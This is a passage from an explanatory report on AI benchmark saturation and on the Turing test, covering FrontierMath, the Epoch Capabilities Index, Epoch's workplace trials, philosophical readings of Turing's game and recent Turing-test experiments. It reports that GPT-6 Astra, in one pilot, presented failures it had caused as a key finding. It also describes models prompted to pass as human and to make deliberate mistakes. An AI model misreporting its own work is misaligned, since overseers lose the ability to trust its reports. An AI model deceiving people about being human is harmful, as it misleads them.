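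Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that staff retire each problem in the collection once someone solves it, since a later model could repeat the answer. They therefore publish no percentage scores. They estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that their programs could verify, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

People and AI systems have already solved some of these problems. An AI first solved one in March 2026. It was a conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had been unable to prove it since 2019, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI later dropped the problem as not notable enough. By the end of July the collection had 50 problems, and at least two of those were solved within a fortnight, according to Epoch AI's log. One was the Hadamard matrix problem, whose solution a researcher at Anthropic credited to three people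 and Claude. The other concerned polynomials whose symmetries form a group called M23, and its solvers said they couldn't clearly separate their own reasoning from the AI's. In September Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label after seeing several problems solved this way.

AI has solved many more open problems outside the collection. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results in OpenAI's October release, from about 4,000 open problems that the company gave its model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems it tried. In November, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. A problem's fame and age are no longer good reasons to expect it to stay unsolved.

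Most announcements of such proofs can't replace a benchmark, because developers rarely disclose how many problems they tried. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call them "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark uses 68 Erdős problems, with the list and the budget fixed in advance. A single attempt per problem still gives a noisy score. In repeated trials, GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three. The official run cost about $20,000. Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all attempts together, which raised the number of solved problems from two to five.

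Collections of open problems are good for showing when AI can do something new but poor for ranking systems, because most models score zero and each solved problem soon stops being a fair test for the next model.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Even if individual benchmarks keep saturating, researchers can still compare models across generations by combining results from many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with the S-shaped curve used in item response theory, but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each benchmark has its own difficulty and steepness, and the curve gives the expected score for a model of a given capability. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from every available result, so a benchmark counts as hard if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it.

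Suppose one model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, and a second, newer model scores 88% on the easy benchmark but only 12% on a hard one. Developers then stop using the easy benchmark and test a third model only on the hard one, where it scores 50%. If both curves have a steepness of 1, a model that scores 50% is level with the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 88% is 2 units above it, and one that scores 12% is 2 units below it. The second model is therefore 2 units more capable than the first, and the third is 2 units more capable than the second. This puts the third model 4 units above the first, although the two never took the same test. They can be compared because the second model took both benchmarks, and neither score was at the benchmark's floor or ceiling.

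Without such overlaps, the scale would break into unconnected pieces. Epoch AI therefore requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and it added older benchmarks to cover a wider range. The scale has no maximum, and its units are set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024.

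The index can stay useful after any one of its benchmarks saturates, but not after all of them do. A saturated benchmark still helps to place older models, but placing new models requires new benchmarks that they haven't mastered. Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. If developers tune a model for popular tests, its index score will be too high, and a model that excels at one specialty may get a score that is too low.

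Combining benchmarks also doesn't remove ties among the leaders. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart listed five models with scores between 166 and 169. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3, a leading model of 2025, runs from 145.3 to 148.5, about as wide as the range of those five scores.

### High on the index, below standard at work

A model can also score near the top of the index and fall short in a real job. Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, with one attempt per task and no human help. Staff graded the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague.

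Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each satisfying 65% of the rubric items. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still a failure, because staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The items the models missed also tend to be the difficult ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models under test.

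By November both companies had newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the index. Hong found that they too fell short of the employee standard.

Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. Epoch AI's work also includes open-ended tasks, such as designing experiments and interpreting the results. In the October round, the leading models did worse on these tasks than on coding and data analysis.

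This kind of test also saturates. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

### Which remedies buy time

The pace of the index helps to distinguish remedies that slow saturation from those that only delay it. Suppose the best score on a benchmark climbs from 10% to 90% as models gain 20 index points. At 14 points a year, the benchmark is useful for about 17 months. If its makers write harder questions with the same spread of difficulty, the climb starts later but still takes 17 months. If they widen the spread so that the climb takes 40 index points, the benchmark lasts nearly three years.

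Raising the pass mark or writing new questions of the same difficulty therefore only delays saturation. The same is true of moving to pictures or longer tasks, unless the new tasks cover a wider range of difficulty. Fresh or private questions still help because they keep leaks from saturating a benchmark early, but they can't stop models from getting better at the task. Adding more questions slows saturation a little, but the cost rises rapidly.

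Uncapped scores and adjustable difficulty slow saturation more, because the same benchmark can measure both weak and strong systems. They suit tasks such as speeding up programs or playing a game with many levels, but do little for questions with one right answer. The index lasts longest, but only if someone keeps adding new benchmarks to it.

Many useful questions have one right answer, so some benchmarks will always need replacing. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI suggests releasing a few of the hardest planned tasks before building the rest. If models solve them right away, the makers have learned something about AI and can drop the project before spending six months on it.

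## What was the Turing test meant to show?

The Turing test is harder to replace than an engineering benchmark because philosophers still disagree about what passing it would prove. When a benchmark saturates, its makers can write a harder one because they know what the old one was meant to measure. Turing's paper sets a more careful standard than many later versions of the test do.

### The game

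Turing introduced the imitation game because he thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He didn't drop the question entirely, since he accepted that people would disagree about whether the game was a fair substitute. He spent much of his paper answering arguments that machines can't think.

The interrogator knows the hidden man and woman only as X and Y, and they type their answers so that their voices don't reveal who is who. The man tries to make the interrogator identify them wrongly. If asked about his hair, he might describe a woman's haircut with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. She can insist that she is the woman, but the man can type the same thing.

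In Turing's imitation game, a machine takes the place of a man who pretends to be a woman. The machine does well if interrogators are wrong as often as they were with the man. Turing was therefore comparing the machine with someone who was also pretending.

Typed messages also keep looks and physical skill out of the contest. Turing didn't want to penalise a machine for losing a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The conversation can cover almost any subject. In his examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, sets a chess problem and asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he explains later that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

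Later in the same paper, Turing varied the game by having the machine play against a man instead of a woman. In a 1952 BBC broadcast, quoted in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007), he described a version in which the machine has to convince a jury that it is a man, and the jury sometimes questions a real man instead. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) takes the 1950 wording literally, so that the machine and a woman both claim to be the woman. An interrogator thinking about the differences between men and women might then overlook signs of a machine.

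### A standard and a forecast

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

A machine passes Turing's test if it fools interrogators as often as men do in the same game. Turing gave no figure for the men's rate, which could be higher or lower than the 30% he forecast for machines. If men fool interrogators in 40% of games, a machine that manages 30% fulfils the forecast but doesn't pass.

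Turing's forecast is easy to mistake for a target. Hayes and Ford do this when they write that he wanted a machine to succeed 70% of the time in conversations of, say, ten minutes, and they also get both numbers wrong. A 70% success rate would be a strange target, because interrogators would have to pick the impostor more than twice as often as the genuine player.

Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century, people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This change in language and a machine meeting his standard could each happen without the other.

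### The polite convention

Turing's reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson shows why he trusted conversation. Jefferson had argued in 1949 that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, in its most extreme form, this view means that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, you could only be sure that another person thinks by being that person. People usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing endlessly about this.

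He added that examiners already use a version of the game in oral exams, where they ask follow-up questions to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it by heart. Turing imagines an examiner questioning a machine that has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call answers like these an "easy contrivance".

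The argument challenges anyone who accepts conversation as enough evidence of thinking in people but not in machines. But we also know that other people have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, so we can doubt that a machine thinks without doubting that other people do. Turing's conclusion was also limited, since he agreed that there was some mystery about consciousness but didn't think anyone had to solve it before answering his question.

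### What would a pass prove?

If the original question is meaningless, it is hard to see how anyone could judge whether the game is a good substitute for it. The philosopher James Moor raised this problem in *An analysis of the turing test* (1976). Shieber's example is whether a machine can calculate square roots, which is a clear question that nobody would accept as a replacement for "Can machines think?" The game is interesting only if it has some connection with thinking, and philosophers have proposed several possible connections.

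**Thinking as a way of behaving.** The usual reading, as Wheeler (2020) notes in *Deceptive Appearances*, is the behaviourist one, that a machine thinks if it behaves in the right way. The crudest version defines intelligence as passing the test. Block (1981) points out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that a gullible judge could then make a machine intelligent. His example is Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The program was about 200 lines long, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

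Block therefore states a better version, in which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. Passing the test once is only evidence of this capacity, because the machine may have been lucky or the judge careless. But once we know that a machine has the capacity, there is no further question whether it really thinks. Shieber compares this to fluency in Italian. Someone who has spoken perfect Italian for an hour can't be faking fluency. People who reject the behaviourist view think intelligence is more like a cold, because someone can fake the symptoms without having the germ.

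Turing probably didn't mean to define thinking. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes him as saying in a 1952 broadcast, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". He also accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail the game because of it. He called this a very strong objection, but said it needn't trouble us if a machine does play well. A pass could therefore be enough to show thinking, even though a failure wouldn't rule it out.

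**Thinking as the best explanation.** Moor treats the test as a source of evidence. We believe that other people think because this helps explain what they do, and he argues that we could come to believe it of a computer for the same reason. If a computer passed a rigorous test, we could justifiably conclude that it probably thinks. Later discoveries could overturn that conclusion, for example if engineers opened the machine and found a radio link to a hidden person.

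On this reading, the strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how often machines that don't think would also pass. A company can estimate the equivalent rate for an invoice test by trying it on systems it knows can't read handwriting. But people disagree about which of the machines that converse well think, so nobody can reliably measure how strong the evidence from a pass is.

The machine's success may also have a better explanation than thinking. In a 1978 exchange that Shieber describes, Douglas Stalker argued that the machine was merely following a computational procedure, and Moor replied that thinking explained its success at least as well. The two explanations compete only if following a procedure rules out thinking, which is part of the dispute.

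Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, argues that Turing took thinking to depend partly on how an observer responds to the machine. She rejects both the view that his test measures behaviour and the view that it looks for evidence of inner processes. If Turing had wanted to measure behaviour, she argues, he could have set the machine a series of tasks, but he measured whether an interrogator was taken in. As for inner processes, Turing agreed in the 1952 broadcast that a judge should not go behind the scenes to criticise how the machine reached its answers.

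Proudfoot relies on an earlier version of the game, from 1948, in which a poor chess player guesses whether the opponent is another poor player or a person following a chess program on paper. Turing introduced it under the heading "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself, so one person might consider a machine intelligent while another who had worked out its rules would not.

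Proudfoot compares intelligence to colour. On some theories, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Similarly, on her reading, a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game in the actual world. A pass would show that the machine is intelligent because the interrogator's response would be part of what makes it intelligent, rather than a clue to some hidden fact.

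This reading explains the design of the game better than the others do. But Turing's 1948 remark is about when we *regard* something as intelligent, so he may have been describing how people judge intelligence rather than what intelligence is. The interrogator's task also fits the theory imperfectly, because a machine could seem highly intelligent and still lose because it didn't seem human.

Some readers doubt that Turing proposed a test at all. Blay Whitby's *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* argues that Turing was careful to speak of a "game" and that later commentators turned it into a test. But Turing twice calls it "our test" in his reply to Jefferson.

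### Could a machine pass without thinking?

Block and the philosopher John Searle both deny that good conversation guarantees a mind. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, then store in a machine those in which the second person always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might work out what one particular person, such as Block's fictional Aunt Bertha, would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

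The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever joke, the credit would go to the programmer who thought of it. His argument has three premises:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, every machine with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine that looks up all its replies could have that capacity.
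3. Such a machine is not intelligent.

So intelligence is more than that capacity, and how a machine produces its replies matters. Block's machine resembles an AI system that gets a perfect benchmark score because every question and answer was in its training data. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy sketched a similar machine in 1956.

The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself estimates that an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, each chosen from about 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. But he argues that the machine only has to be conceivable, because the behaviourist is making a claim about what intelligence is. If someone defined life in a way that made paper clips alive, the definition would be wrong even if the world contained no paper clips.

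Shieber accepts that the machine is conceivable but calculates how quickly an interrogator could expose one that had to fit inside the universe. He uses a deliberately generous estimate that the universe can store 10²⁰⁰ bits, or about 2⁶⁶⁴. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of possible conversations. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at a normal rate, there are more possible conversations than the universe could store. Even if it could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, about 800 words would be enough to expose the machine.

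A machine could still store some conversations and happen to be tested only on those. Shieber calculates how unlikely this is for a machine that can handle no more than half of all possible conversations. If an interrogator tries k conversations at random, the probability that the machine handles at least three-quarters of them is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about one in 500 for 100 conversations and one in 10²⁷ for 1,000. For 300, Shieber gives one in 10¹⁰, but his formula gives about one in 140 million.

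Many real interrogators will start with the same few questions rather than choose conversations at random, and a programmer can prepare for those questions. Block suggests a smaller machine of this kind, which combines some stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. It would only have to do as well as most people, who get bored, misread questions and talk about themselves. Shieber's calculation rules out a machine that has memorised everything, but not this smaller one, which only an alert interrogator might expose.

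How much the impossible size of Block's machine matters depends on what the test is for. If Turing was defining intelligence, a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute him, and Block is right. If a pass is only evidence about machines that people can build, a machine too large for the universe hardly weakens that evidence. Proudfoot's reading also avoids the problem, because it covers only the actual world. She notes that Block conceded in 1995 that his machine was not physically possible. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

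Block has a second example that Shieber's size limit doesn't affect. In it, a computer calculates the movements of every particle in someone's body to work out what that person would type. It wouldn't need to store every conversation, and it could continue for a year as easily as for an hour. Block thought that it would arguably not be intelligent. That conclusion is much less obvious here than for the lookup machine, and Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that Block's own remarks about such simulations went too far.

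Searle's argument is more ambitious, because he aims to show that running a program, however sophisticated, can never be enough for understanding. In *The Chinese Room*, an extract from his 1980 paper, he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules, in English, for matching one set of symbols with another. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. The argument runs as follows:

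1. A person could follow a program's rules by hand and give the same answers as a computer running it.
2. That person would still not understand Chinese.
3. The computer has nothing more to understand with than the person has.

Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand Chinese either, even if its answers would pass the Turing test. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he explains this using intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something. He holds that brains produce intentionality through their physical causes and effects. He doesn't rule out an artificial thing that thinks, but he says its makers would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, not just write the right program.

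The best-known answer, listed first in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, is the systems reply. It holds that the man is only one part of the room, as a processor is one part of a computer. Even if he doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system of man, rules and symbols might. On this view, the third premise fails because the computer running its program corresponds to the whole room, not just the man.

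Searle responded that if the man memorised the rules and symbols and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that the memorised program might understand things the man doesn't, because his own thoughts would have no access to its meaning. That sounds odd, but our intuitions may be unreliable here, since it is also odd to imagine a man memorising a program that can answer any question in Chinese.

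The systems reply shows only that the man's lack of understanding doesn't settle whether the room understands. If a machine passes the Turing test, someone already sure that programs can't produce understanding will look for another explanation of its success, but someone who is unsure can still count the pass as evidence of understanding.

### Does the test measure anything useful?

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French accepts that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but argues that the test is too closely tied to human life to be useful. He compares it to a test of flight on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there agree that a machine can fly if they can never tell it apart from a seagull on radar. Anything that passes can fly, but helicopters, jets and hummingbirds would all fail.

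French's case depends on what he calls subcognitive questions, which reveal the unconscious associations people build up over their lives. An interrogator might ask both players to rate, from 0 to 10, how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. Most people would reject "Flugblogs", perhaps because it sounds like "ugh" and "blob", but find "Flugly" rather sweet. The interrogator might also use ordinary words and ask how good dry leaves are as hiding places, or pens as weapons. The interrogator puts the questions to a sample of people beforehand, then identifies the human as the player whose answers are closer to the sample's average.

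His argument can be set out like this:

1. People's answers to these questions depend on associations that come from living a human life.
2. A machine that hasn't lived such a life won't have the same associations.
3. A good interrogator can ask enough of these questions to expose the difference.

A machine without human experience would therefore fail, however intelligent it was. French argues that banning such questions as unfair wouldn't work, because nobody could separate them from ordinary questions about jokes, poetry or advertising, which depend on the same associations. In a later paper, *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he argues that such questions can even reveal physical differences between players the interrogator can't see.

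The second premise is the weakest, because people's writing contains many traces of these associations. In 2001 Peter Turney claimed that a simple program could find human-like answers by counting how often words appeared together in 350 million web pages. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* replied that the program failed even on simple examples, because it couldn't account for context or the relations between concepts. The paper added that a clever interrogator would still expose a computer that could answer many such questions.

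That was a fair objection to Turney's program, but it is much weaker against modern language models, which learn from far more text and take context into account. French's scoring rule may even favour them. One person's ratings will often differ from the average, but a model that has learned from the writing of millions of people could come very close to it. An interrogator who followed French's rule would then mistake the machine for the human, though one who used a different rule might learn to distrust answers that were too typical.

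French also concluded that a test that rewards human habits is a poor measure of intelligence in general, since an intelligent machine with different habits would fail. This holds whether or not machines can answer his questions. Turing had already accepted the risk that an intelligent machine might fail. The test also gives no scale on which a sparrow has some intelligence, a dog more and an adult human more still. In 2012, French recommended in *Moving beyond the Turing Test* that researchers build computers to interact with people rather than imitate them.

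Hayes and Ford, two AI researchers, thought the test had become a harmful goal for their field. They cited a 1993 textbook that defined AI as the attempt to build a system that could reliably pass the test. One of their objections was that the test counts a failure to detect a difference as success. Psychology students learn to avoid such experiments, because someone who looked harder might have found a difference. If interrogators can't tell a machine from a person, the machine may be intelligent, or the interrogators may have asked the wrong questions.

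More games can solve part of this problem. If interrogators are wrong in half of 100 independent games, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. With 1,000 games it falls to about 3, so researchers can show that any difference from the human rate is small. But the results only cover those interrogators and the questions they asked, so another 10,000 games with the same kind of interrogator would not show what an expert could find.

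Interrogators also change, so the same machine's score can rise or fall over the years. Weizenbaum's program seemed quite human to some people when it first appeared. By the time of the Loebner competition, an annual contest based on the Turing test, judges recognised a program as a machine as soon as it behaved anything like Weizenbaum's. Some judges even took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative and well-composed paragraphs.

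Hayes and Ford add that the test gives no credit for partial progress. That is true if the only results are pass and fail, but Turing's standard compares error rates, which researchers can report on a continuous scale. A machine that fools interrogators in 20% of games has done better than one that fools them in 5%. The difference is harder to interpret, since the better machine may just be better at hiding its mistakes.

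Hayes and Ford worry mainly that the game rewards deception. A machine has to hide any ability that people lack and persuade the judge that its human rival is the machine. One Loebner-winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then corrected it at human speed. Hayes and Ford argue that researchers who took the game as their goal would build "an artificial con artist". They compare this to attaching a beak and feathers to an aeroplane. Engineers made progress on flight when they stopped copying birds and worked separately on problems such as lift and stability.

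This is a good argument against making the test a research goal, but Turing asked only about imaginable computers, so his paper gives little support for using the test that way. Hayes and Ford were too quick to dismiss human-like conversation when they said a truly human-like program would be "nearly useless". Many people now use chatbots because they can talk to them in ordinary language. But these systems can be useful without convincing anyone that they are human, and pretending to be worse at arithmetic would make them less useful.

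## What happened when machines passed the Turing test?

Chatbots fooled some judges for decades before one passed a carefully controlled version of the Turing test. The best-known contest was the Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019. Each contest paid a few thousand dollars to the most convincing program. There was also a $25,000 prize for a program that fooled half the judges in a three-player game, and a $100,000 prize for a machine that also had a robot body. Nobody won either of the larger prizes, as Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Rigorous Turing Test*.

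In June 2014, 33% of the 30 judges at an event in London took a program called Eugene Goostman for a human after five minutes of typed conversation. The organiser, Kevin Warwick, treated Turing's forecast of 30% as the pass mark and announced that a machine had passed. With so few judges, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 19% to 51%. The program claimed to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to forgive its bad English and ignorance. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it answered "something between 2 and 4" and changed the subject.

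Language models made the Turing test much harder for human judges. In *Human or Not?*, an online game with more than 1.5 million players, each player chatted for two minutes with a hidden partner and guessed whether it was a person or a bot. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that players were right 68% of the time overall but only 60% when the partner was a bot.

Results from games with one hidden partner are hard to interpret because a guess depends partly on how many bots the player expects to meet. In one such study, which Wellyanto and colleagues also cite, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games. The same interrogators judged real people to be human 66% of the time, so a rate near 50% did not mean that GPT-4 matched people.

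### The San Diego experiments

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) avoided this problem by having each interrogator question a person and a machine at once and decide which was the person. They released their first results in 2025 and published the full study in the journal PNAS in May 2026.

The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side and had five minutes to question both witnesses, who each tried to seem human. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

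The language models received one of two prompts. The plain prompt contained instructions to convince the interrogator that the model was human, along with background such as the rules and recent news. The persona prompt added a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona, and the two models that used it, after trying five prompts and seven models in a pilot study. They also included ELIZA, Weizenbaum's 1960s program, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

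A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

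When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators in both groups judged it, rather than the real person, to be the human in significantly more than half of its games.

Llama's 56% is less informative because it averages different results from two groups. Prolific workers chose Llama as the human in significantly more than half of their games, while undergraduates chose it in slightly less than half. The 19-point gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students did better because they had more in common with their human witnesses and could ask about campus slang or places to eat lunch. Even so, they chose GPT-4.5 over their fellow students in 69% of games.

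Without the persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group. When the two groups are combined, GPT-4.5's 12-point lead over ELIZA is significant, but that is a small lead over such a simple program.

Some of the credit for passing the test may therefore belong to the people who wrote the persona. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions, and that a developer could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. The persona also contained no answers, so the model still had to improvise a conversation with a stranger. But the result shows a gap in what the models could do unaided. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so.

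### What the interrogators asked

Turing imagined interrogators asking about sonnets, chess and arithmetic. In the San Diego study, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61%, asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in 50%, and asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%.

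Questions about human experience and the weather were among the least useful. Models' training data includes a lot of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily produce more of it. Interrogators were right most often when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. Few did either, and those who did may have been better interrogators in general, so it is unclear whether these tricks would work for everyone.

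When explaining their verdicts, interrogators most often cited the witness's writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, an earlier study with one hidden partner, also found that style and social behaviour mattered more than intelligence as people usually understand it. In San Diego, interrogators' verdicts were among the most accurate when they picked a witness as human because it didn't know something an AI would know.

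Expectations about AI also explain some of ELIZA's wins. Several interrogators judged it human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of them consistently predicted which interrogators would identify the human.

### Would more time expose the machine?

Temtsin and colleagues argue that a five-minute limit may explain why machines pass. They ran an experiment in person at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with the interrogator in a separate room and no time limit. Each participant played only once. In 37 games, the interrogator had to tell a person from a machine. In another 37, a man and a woman played Turing's original game, whose results set the standard the machine has to meet.

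Interrogators correctly identified the machine in 36 of 37 games, but they were right in only 16 of the 37 man-woman games. The men fooled them in 57% of games and the machine in 3%, far short of Turing's standard.

But the machine was GPT-4-Turbo, which is much older than the models that passed in San Diego. Its prompt may have hurt its performance by requiring both formal language and frequent grammatical errors. GPT-4o, a newer model, also did poorly in San Diego when it had no persona. Temtsin and colleagues think their result might extend to other language models because progress has become incremental, but later experiments with newer models make that hard to accept.

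The time limit is a less convincing explanation. In the New Zealand games, interrogators who took longer were not significantly more accurate. Games against the machine lasted about 14 minutes on average, close to the 15 minutes that Jones and Bergen allowed in a second experiment. That experiment had 205 Prolific workers and 396 games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%.

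Temtsin and colleagues note that these win rates are closer to 50% than the best five-minute result was. The change from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 could account for some of that difference. Llama is a fairer comparison because it used the same persona against Prolific workers in both experiments. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, which could be due to chance. Extra time may help interrogators a little, but 15 minutes wasn't enough for them to pick out the person reliably.

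Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed the time limit and tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, in Finnish. They expected the model to fail, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish is very different from formal Finnish. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but each judge typically asked only five questions while also answering someone else's. The 15-minute games in San Diego probably contained more questions, since they had a median of 22 messages per conversation, counting both sides. The model also had some help, because its instructions included the length of the human's answer for it to match.

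Segersven and Henttonen counted the result as a pass because it didn't differ significantly from chance. That rule makes a small experiment easier to pass than a large one. With undecided verdicts excluded, the judges' true accuracy could be from about 35% to 67%, so they may have had a modest ability to spot the machine.

The Finnish study weakens the objection that a person has to tell the model how to seem human. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to GPT-5.2 and asked it to write its own prompt. The prompt described a young Finnish adult who chats casually, leaves some sentences unfinished, forgets details and avoids lists, and its stated aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful". GPT-5.2 evidently worked out much of what the San Diego researchers had to spell out for older models.

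Judges in Finland also relied on a misleading cue. They mentioned colloquial Finnish in 23 of their assessments, always as a sign of a human. They were right in two of those, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. They did better when they looked for known weaknesses of language models, though that advantage could be due to chance.

People can still identify machines in some other settings. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports an experiment with several humans and AI agents in which people classified 72% of the participants correctly. Most participants were apparently AI agents, so someone who called everyone a machine would have scored about as well. But the study's other figures imply that people recognised 66% of the humans and mistook only about a quarter of the AI agents for human. The agents' messages were more than three times as long as people's, a giveaway that a better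 prompt might remove.

Speech is harder to imitate than text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that talk aloud, and listeners correctly judged 84% of the conversations between a person and a machine. The evidence for a pass therefore covers typed, mostly short conversations with models playing a suitable character.

### What a win rate means

The three-party game has a different scale from most benchmarks. Interrogators who can't tell the machine from the person will pick the machine as the human about half the time, so a score of 50% means the two are indistinguishable. A machine can score higher than that, and GPT-4.5 did so by a wide margin.

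Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human 73% of the time, which means they detected a difference between it and the human witnesses but misinterpreted it. Someone who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. In this sense, the persona made GPT-4.5 easier to tell apart from people, because its win rate was 23 points above 50% with the persona and only 14 points below 50% without it.

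Jones and Bergen explain this by saying that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave. A machine can match their idea of a person better than a real person does. Jones and Bergen accept that a rate far above 50% could count as a failure to be indistinguishable, but note that people differ too. If two people competed as witnesses, interrogators might prefer one most of the time because of that person's manner. The human witnesses might also have done better if they had been told to act like a shy 19-year-old and use slang.

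That is a good reply if the question is whether a machine can take a person's place in a conversation. It is less certain that GPT-4.5 met Turing's own standard, because Jones and Bergen didn't run the man-woman game. In New Zealand the men's rate was 57%, with a 95% interval from about 41% to 72%. GPT-4.5 could probably have matched similar men in San Diego, but different interrogators might have been harder or easier to fool.

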